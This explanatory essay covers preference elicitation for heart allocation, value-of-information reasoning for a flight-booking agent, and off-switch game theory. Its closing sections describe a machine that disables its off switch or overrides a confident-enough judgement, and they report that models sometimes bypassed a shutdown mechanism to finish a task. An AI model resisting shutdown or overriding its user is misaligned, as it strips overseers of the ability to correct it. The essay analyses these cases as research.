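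The lung weights came only partly from this exercise. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that finds the weights needed to reach chosen targets, such as the fewest deaths with a median distance of 200 nautical miles. The lung committee chose a weight of 10% for efficient placement, which favours nearby patients. The analysis had suggested that a lower weight would send lungs farther without saving many more lives, and that a higher one would lead to more deaths. The October study also estimates how people trade one outcome against another, and its policy can be more complicated than a weighted sum of patients' characteristics.

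Asking only about outcomes can miss that some people care about the decision itself. In the heart exercise, priority for past organ donors got 14.1% of the weight. Someone might believe that the system owes these donors a heart regardless of the effect on the yearly totals, but they couldn't express that belief by comparing totals.

### Six measures and about 40 questions

With advice from clinical experts, Zilberstein and colleagues chose six measures. The last two columns give the results of the survey:

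| Measure | Range | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5–22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival of patients who get no transplant | 50–100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 40–100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 20–80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 20–80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
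| Average distance a heart travels | 0–1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Life years gained are the extra years a recipient can expect compared with staying on the waiting list. The researchers used a linear utility function, a weighted sum like the one for the flights. They chose it partly because they proved that the number of questions needed to find the best outcome can grow exponentially with the number of objectives if all one knows is that people want more of each good thing.

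Each question offered two options, each a set of results scored on six measures, and a third answer, "too close to call". The squares of each option's scores added up to 1, so neither option could be better on every measure. Because of this rule, a person's favourite among all such options has scores in the same proportions as their weights, so an algorithm that finds the favourite also finds the weights.

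The algorithm starts with up to 30 cutting-plane questions, each comparing two options that score equally under its current estimate of the weights. If the weights are still too uncertain, it turns to a list of millions of options and discards any that can't be the favourite under the weights still possible. It then draws a random sample of the remaining options, asks the person to rank the sample through pairwise comparisons, discards every option the ranking rules out, and repeats. If the answers are consistent, the final weights are within a chosen distance of the true ones, and the expected number of questions has a limit, which cutting planes alone don't provide.

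The researchers first compared methods on simulated people with random weights, allowing up to 250 questions. Random questions never reached the target accuracy, and the sorting method alone took more than 100 questions to reach the stricter targets. Cutting planes took up to about 50. The hybrid took fewer questions than all of these methods and minimax regret, and about as many as attribute-wise binary search, a method from 2024. When answers were noisy, the hybrid's error was 30% lower than attribute-wise binary search's. The comparison left out Bayesian methods.

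Twenty-six people then completed the real survey, answering between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. On the ten random test questions, the fitted formulas exactly matched 75.8% of people's answers, or 80.0% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call".

Language models that read people's explanations did no better than the linear formula. For the thirteen respondents who had explained at least one answer, the formula got 82.3% of the test questions right, and the best language-model method got 79.2%. That is a difference of four answers out of 130, which is weak evidence that the formula is better but stronger evidence that the language models added nothing. The models tested were GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-6-luna and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

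As with the traveller's refundable ticket, converting the weights into familiar units is a useful check. By the average weights, sending each heart 100 miles farther is as bad as losing about 0.18 life years per heart. Raising the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities by one percentage point is worth about 0.07 life years per heart. The survey's screens were based on about 3,500 hearts a year and 1,000 such patients, so that percentage point means ten more transplants for them, worth about 240 life years in total, or 24 each. That is more than twice what an average transplant gains under the final policy. Some respondents might accept this figure, and others might want to revise their answers.

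### From weights to a policy

To train the policy, the researchers took records from January to March 2019 and used an integer program to choose recipients, given data on which hearts and patients came next. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices using only the information available at the time of each choice. The network corrects each patient's predicted life years gained. For example, it might lower the score of a patient who can easily get another heart. Each heart goes to the compatible patient with the highest corrected score.

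They tested the policy in a simulation using records from April to December 2019. For comparison, a greedy rule gave each heart to the patient with the most predicted life years to gain and ignored everything else:

| | Current policy | Greedy rule | Final policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
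| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Average miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the hindsight utility | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The ratios in the last row depend on where the utility scale starts, which is arbitrary. The published utilities fit the weights and ranges if distance counts as a negative score, but the survey scored distance from 0 to 1, with 1 for no travel. Using the survey's scale would add 0.04 to every utility and raise the current policy's ratio from 0.66 to 0.69 without any change to the policy. Comparing differences in utility avoids this problem. By this measure, the greedy rule achieves 77% of the possible improvement over the current policy,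 and the final policy achieves 84%.

About nine-tenths of the final policy's gain in utility over the current one comes from life years, which the greedy rule also delivers, so most of the improvement requires no survey. The survey mainly helps the two groups of disadvantaged patients. With the patient numbers used in the survey, the final policy would provide about 50 more transplants a year than the greedy rule for patients from disadvantaged communities, and about 80 more for patients who are hard to match, though some patients belong to both groups. In exchange, each heart would add 0.11 fewer life years on average.

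Average distance rose by 20%, from 610 to 731 miles. Under the average weights, this is only as bad as losing 0.22 life years per heart. But the hindsight solution averages 322 miles, and its shorter distances account for about two-thirds of its remaining advantage over the final policy.

Experience with lungs is a reason to take distance more seriously. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports that after the points system began in March 2023, lungs travelled farther and more of them went to patients out of the required order. In May 2026 the network raised the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15%. *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains the increase as a way to simplify logistics and improve compliance. The Lung Transplant Foundation, which campaigns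 against the change, reports that the network's lung committee opposed it unanimously. People answering a survey may not realise that longer journeys can make the system harder to run.

### What each weakness could change

The respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. The study doesn't report how many were patients, donors' relatives or transplant staff. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. People who quit may find such trade-offs harder or more objectionable, so the average weights and the 75.8% accuracy could differ in a fuller sample. Even for people similar to the respondents, 26 responses are too few to establish firmly that life years matter more to them than survival on the waiting list.

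In this simulation, the final policy does better than the current policy on every measure except distance, so different weights would probably not change which of the two scores higher. If the other five weights kept their proportions, the weight on distance would have to rise from 0.04 to above about 0.54 for the current policy to score higher. The final policy's lead over the greedy rule is more sensitive to the weights, and would disappear if the combined weight on the two disadvantaged groups fell from 0.19 to below about 0.04.

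Averaging hides people who hold such views. The weight on hard-to-match patients has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must give them a large weight and many almost none. Someone who gave no weight to either disadvantaged group, but otherwise had average priorities, would prefer the greedy rule. As with the visa note, combining people's preferences in another way could produce a different result.

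The wording on the screen may also have affected the weights. In a sample question reproduced in the study, one option's survival rate is 13.8 points higher, which the screen presents as 692 fewer deaths a year. That figure applies the rate to all of the roughly 5,000 patients, but the study defines the rate as covering only patients who get no transplant. Counting only those patients, about 1,200 in this example, gives a difference of about 130 deaths. If other questions used the same calculation, people probably gave survival too much weight. This would barely affect the ranking of the four policies, whose survival rates differ by at most 0.3 points, but it could distort the results of an optimiser that had more room to trade survival for something else.

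The sample question also shows a limit of the linear formula. One percentage point of survival saves about 11 lives when 77% of patients get transplants and about 26 when 47.5% do, but the formula gives it the same value in both cases. A more flexible formula could change the balance between the greedy rule and the final policy, but it could favour the current policy only if it made an extra 121 miles matter more than all the other differences combined.

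The most serious doubt concerns the life years, because no one observed how long patients would have lived under a different allocation. The researchers estimated this with survival models and used the same predictions to help choose recipients and to score the result. The optimiser's curse therefore inflates the scores of the greedy rule and the final policy much more than the current policy's, because the current tiers don't use these predictions. Without any gain in life years, the final policy's lead over the current one would shrink from 0.133 to about 0.013. The researchers also fitted the models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test period. Choosing recipients with one model and scoring the result with another, fitted to different patients, would give a fairer estimate.

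Old records also cannot show how hospitals would respond to new rules. At a meeting of the network's heart committee, members heard that more than 60% of adults at the highest level of urgency had reached it through an exception request (OPTN, 2025). If a new policy gave priority based on different medical details, hospitals would have a reason to emphasise those instead, and the simulated gains could shrink.

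## Finding the stage that failed and deciding whether to ask or act

Suppose the agent books flight A, and the traveller says C would have been better. The quickest way to find the faulty stage is to score C with the agent's formula. With no landing deadline, the integer program's formula gives total costs of $1,164 for A and $947 for C. If the agent used this formula, its search failed, because the formula ranked C first. If no variable represented C, or C broke a constraint the traveller never set, the formulation was wrong.

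The remaining possibility is that the formula ranked A first. At $5.40 an hour, for example, A costs about $386 and C about $558. If the traveller's answers implied $54, the agent wrote the formula incorrectly. If the answers implied $5.40, the interview went wrong.

### Tests for each stage

The agent tests the preferences by asking for several new comparisons and counting how many the formula predicts correctly. It tests the formulation by changing a constraint and checking that the answer changes as it should, or by running a case with an obvious answer, such as two identical flights with different fares. It tests the solution by giving the same formulation to a second solver, or by trying a case small enough to check every combination.

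| Symptom | Likely stage | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option the person prefers also scores better on the formula | Solving | Second solver, or a small case with a known optimum | Search longer, or use an exact method |
| The preferred option is missing or breaks a constraint | Formulation | Change the constraint, and run cases with known answers | Correct the variables or constraints |
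| The preferred option scores worse, and the formula doesn't match the person's answers | Formulation | Read the numbers back to the person | Correct the formula |
| The preferred option scores worse, although the formula matches the person's answers | Elicitation | New comparisons, in a different format | Ask again, and look for a missing objective |
| No option satisfies the constraints | Formulation, or wishes that conflict | Check the data, then find the smallest change that helps | Correct the data, or ask which limit can move |
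| Results keep falling short of their scores | Estimates, or a proxy objective | Compare predictions with results | Shrink the estimates, or replace the proxy |

Some of these symptoms can mislead. A formula may fail on new comparisons because the person's answers vary. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect formula will predict only about 80% of their choices, so the agent should repeat a few questions to find out what score is possible. A missing objective can also make answers look inconsistent, as when a traveller cares about refunds but the agent records only price and time. A formula that passes the test can still be wrong if the new questions repeat the wording that distorted the old answers.

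Two solvers that agree may both have solved the same wrong problem. A weak search can also hide a bad objective function by never reaching the options that the function overrates. If recommendations get worse after a solver upgrade, the objective function is the first thing to check.

### Which errors matter

An analysis usually contains several errors, and most don't affect the choice. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing whether the decision changes. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* recommends it for public decisions, where people often disagree about utilities and need to know how much the disagreement matters. For the flights, flight C stays best until one of these inputs crosses a threshold:

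| Input | Value used | C stops being best |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour | $54 | Below about $27 |
| Chance of cancelling | 8% | Below about 1% |
| Fare for C | $560 | Above about $602 |
| Journey time for C | 8 hours | Above about 8 hours 43 minutes |

The agent could misjudge the value of an hour by almost half and still book the right flight. The journey time deserves more attention, because a long queue at the airport could add 43 minutes. A small error in the fare could also change the choice, but the agent can look the fare up.

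Changing one input at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. C is still best if an hour is worth $40 or if the chance of cancelling is 3%, but if both are true, B is ahead by about $3. The analyst should also try plausible combinations, especially of inputs that share a source.

### What an answer is worth

Sensitivity analysis shows that an input could change the choice, but not whether it is worth a question. For that, the agent needs the value of information, which decision analysts worked out in the 1960s:

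value of asking = average, over the possible answers, of the best expected value after each answer − the best expected value now

Suppose the agent knows the swing weights for time (100 points) and price (80), but thinks refundability is equally likely to be worth 40 points or nothing. The flights then score as follows, in points:

| | Refundability worth 40 | Refundability worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
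| Book B | 118.6 | 118.6 | 118.6 |
| Book C | 157.7 | 117.7 | 137.7 |
| Ask, then book the better flight | 157.7 | 118.6 | 138.1 |

If the agent doesn't ask, it should book C. That choice is wrong half the time, but the traveller then loses only 0.86 points, so a perfect answer is worth about 0.43 points, or $3. For a traveller who values their time at $54 an hour, the question isn't worth asking if it takes more than about three and a half minutes.

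The question's value depends on the fares. If C cost $700, booking it would lose 19.5 points whenever refundability was worth nothing, and the same answer would be worth about $73. A rule based on information gain would rate the question very highly regardless of the fares, because the answer would resolve all the agent's uncertainty.

Unreliable answers are worth less. If 10% of answers are wrong and the traveller says that refunds don't matter, there is still a 10% chance that refundability is worth 40 points, which adds 4 points to C on average. At the original fare, that keeps C ahead, so the agent would book C whatever the traveller said, and the question is worth nothing. At a fare of $700, the question is still worth about $58.

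In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this calculation into REVOIR, a language-model assistant. REVOIR lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each question would improve its action. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

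In simulated cooking tasks where users had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when given examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than a method that always asked. However, the users were simulated. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together.

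The assistant may also be able to act first and let the user correct it. In a separate question-answering test, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's total number of questions and corrections, while the totals for all the other methods rose. If the airline allowed free cancellation for a day, the agent could book C and tell the traveller why. Acting first only works while the action is reversible. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing a decision to a person is most valuable before the agent commits, and may become less valuable as side effects accumulate.

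### Asking, relaxing or acting

If no flight satisfies the traveller's constraints, more questions about their tastes won't produce one. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, built a benchmark that separates missing preferences, unclear objectives and impossible constraints. In one example, four residents rank four apartments:

| Apartment | Ranks from the four residents | Worst rank | Sum of ranks | First places | Rent | Commute |
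|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 1, 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9,500 | 36 min |
| 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 39 min |
| 3 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 10,000 | 18 min |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4, 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7,000 | 52 min |

The benchmark turns this information into six separate tasks. They form three pairs, and in each pair the model should act in one task but not in the other:

| What the model receives | Correct step |
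|---|---|
| A rule to make the worst rank as good as possible, but not how the first resident orders apartments 1 and 3 | Act: apartment 1 wins either way |
| The same rule, but not how the first resident orders apartments 1 and 2 | Ask the resident, because the answer decides the winner |
| Two possible rules, the lowest sum of ranks or the most first places | Act: apartment 4 wins under both |
| The same two rules, or possibly the worst-rank rule | Ask which rule applies |
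| The worst-rank rule, with rent up to 10,000 and a commute of up to 18 minutes | Act: only apartment 3 qualifies |
| The same, with rent up to 7,000 | Relax a limit: allow rent of 10,000 (apartment 3) or a commute of 52 minutes (apartment 4) |

The main test has 4,320 tasks in 720 groups of six, and also covers meetings, the allocation of objects, and matching. GPT-6 Astra chose the correct step in 92.6% of tasks but got all six right in only 65% of groups. Independent errors at that rate would leave about 63% of groups fully right, so the 65% figure isn't evidence of an extra weakness. Of Astra's 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it should simply have acted. It failed on 14% of those tasks and on fewer than 1% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them in tasks where it should have acted.

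The response format had a large effect. Li and colleagues gave 2,160 of the tasks to three models with the original instructions, with exact instructions on what each answer must contain, and with an added request for evidence, such as the best option under each possible preference. A fully correct response also needed a valid action, question or repair:

| Model | Original: correct step / fully correct | Exact instructions | With evidence |
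|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% / 50.8% | 94.6% / 94.4% | 97.6% / 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7% / 32.2% | 90.6% / 87.1% | 94.2% / 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% / 50.8% | 95.8% / 95.8% | 97.0% / 97.0% |

Much of the jump in fully correct responses reflects poor original instructions. In the main test, Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests but failed the full check every time because it left out a field that the instructions had not clearly requested. The rise in correct steps is more interesting because it means that describing the answer more precisely in the instructions also improved the decision.

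The benchmark counts a question as necessary whenever no single option is best in every case, however little is at stake. By that standard, the agent should ask about refundability even when the answer is worth $3. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found, by contrast, that ordinary reasoning models asked too little, and asked even less as they put more effort into reasoning. The researchers think the models spent the extra effort on composing a better answer rather than on considering whether a question would help. Since the two tests found opposite faults, a developer should measure both unnecessary questions and missed ones in the setting where the agent will work.

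### Why an uncertain machine would defer

The value of information can also give a machine a reason to accept correction. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff, the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version in which the machine is considering an action worth U to the person. The machine can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the person choose.

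A person who never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Waiting is worth strictly more than either whenever the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that a booking would gain the traveller $60 and a 20% chance that it would cost them $100. Booking at once is worth $28 on average. Waiting is worth $48, because the traveller would stop a bad booking. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the agent is more certain or the traveller makes mistakes:

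| Agent's confidence that the booking is good | Traveller's error rate | Book at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | $28.00 | $48.00 |
| 80% | 20% | $28.00 | $34.40 |
| 80% | 50%, a coin toss | $28.00 | $14.00 |
| 99% | 5% | $58.40 | $56.38 |
| 100% | 0% | $60.00 | $60.00 |

A coin toss carries no information about U, so the agent has no reason to wait for it. An agent that is 99% sure will override a traveller who is right 95% of the time. This may be sensible, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board, but it is dangerous if the agent's confidence is misplaced. Making the agent as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because the agent would then be of little use. In their model, the agent is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

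The machine can also lose its reason to wait if it has another way to learn what the person wants. It might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Communication costs have a similar effect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that with such a cost, a machine that is certain never defers, even to someone who never errs. An uncertain machine defers only if the expected gain covers the cost, as in the $3 question.

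Private information is a subtler problem. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs for running the code:

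| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best joint policy, which averages 1.75, the assistant waits only when it has new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. If the assistant could first tell the user which code it had, always waiting would average 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, sometimes makes the machine defer less.

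These results all assume a machine that tries to maximise the person's utility, but language models are not built to do that. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

### When forced choices make people look unreliable

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that an assistant should let people say that they cannot compare two options. If the traveller has to choose between the meeting and the birthday several times, their answers will change, and a machine that assumes a single utility function will treat the changes as mistakes. If it is also certain of its own estimate, it will conclude that deferring to someone so unreliable is never best.

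If the traveller can answer "I can't compare these", the machine can represent work and family with separate utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person under every one of those utility functions. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, because the machine may be unable to rank deferring against acting.

The argument is strongest against machines that produce a single best estimate. In 1,000 simulations of learning from 30 noisy comparisons, a machine of this type never deferred, while three machines that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Forced choices may therefore be less harmful if the machine remains uncertain about what the person wants.

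### When imperfect alignment is good enough

People often delegate to others who don't fully share their aims, such as financial advisers who charge fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is reasonable to do the same with an AI system. The framework weighs how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options it can find or use.

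Delegating every possible decision to an AI system requires near-perfect alignment. It can be proved, under some technical assumptions, that a person should do so only if learning the system's beliefs and values would bring the person to agree with its ranking of any two options. Delegating a particular type of decision requires much less alignment, because the person needs only to expect better results on the decisions likely to come up, and the system's greater reach can make up for some misalignment.

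In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values. Each faces one box at random and opens it if its average payoff isn't negative. Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five:

| Box | Equally likely payoffs | Average | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67, so neither opens it | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
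| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Herrmann and colleagues score each person by adding the losses they accept to the gains they miss, then subtracting the gains they collect, so a lower score is better. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so Alice should delegate to Bob. Herrmann and colleagues add that she should still delegate if Bob charged a fee of less than 1.46, the difference between their scores.

That last step doesn't always hold, because the score counts missed gains as losses. Alice's average payoff is 0.67 alone and Bob's is 1.90, so delegating is worth only 1.23 to Alice. Comparing average payoffs is safer, because a fee of 1.40 would pass the scoring test but leave Alice worse off, with an average of 0.50.

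The same comparison works for the flights. Suppose the traveller, searching alone, would find only A and B, and would book B at a total cost of $986. An agent that also finds C saves them $39, even if it values an hour at $30 instead of $54. If it values an hour at $20, it books A and leaves them $178 worse off than if they had searched alone. So the agent's values need only be roughly right, but an error large enough to change the booking costs far more than the agent's wider search saves.

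The traveller also has to judge the agent's values correctly. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who can either delegate a decision or spend effort studying it themselves, and shows that misjudging the system's alignment can distort that choice. The traveller can delegate a few routine bookings and compare the results with what they would have chosen. Herrmann and colleagues suggest such trial and error for repeated decisions with low stakes, but warn that it becomes less useful as the stakes rise.
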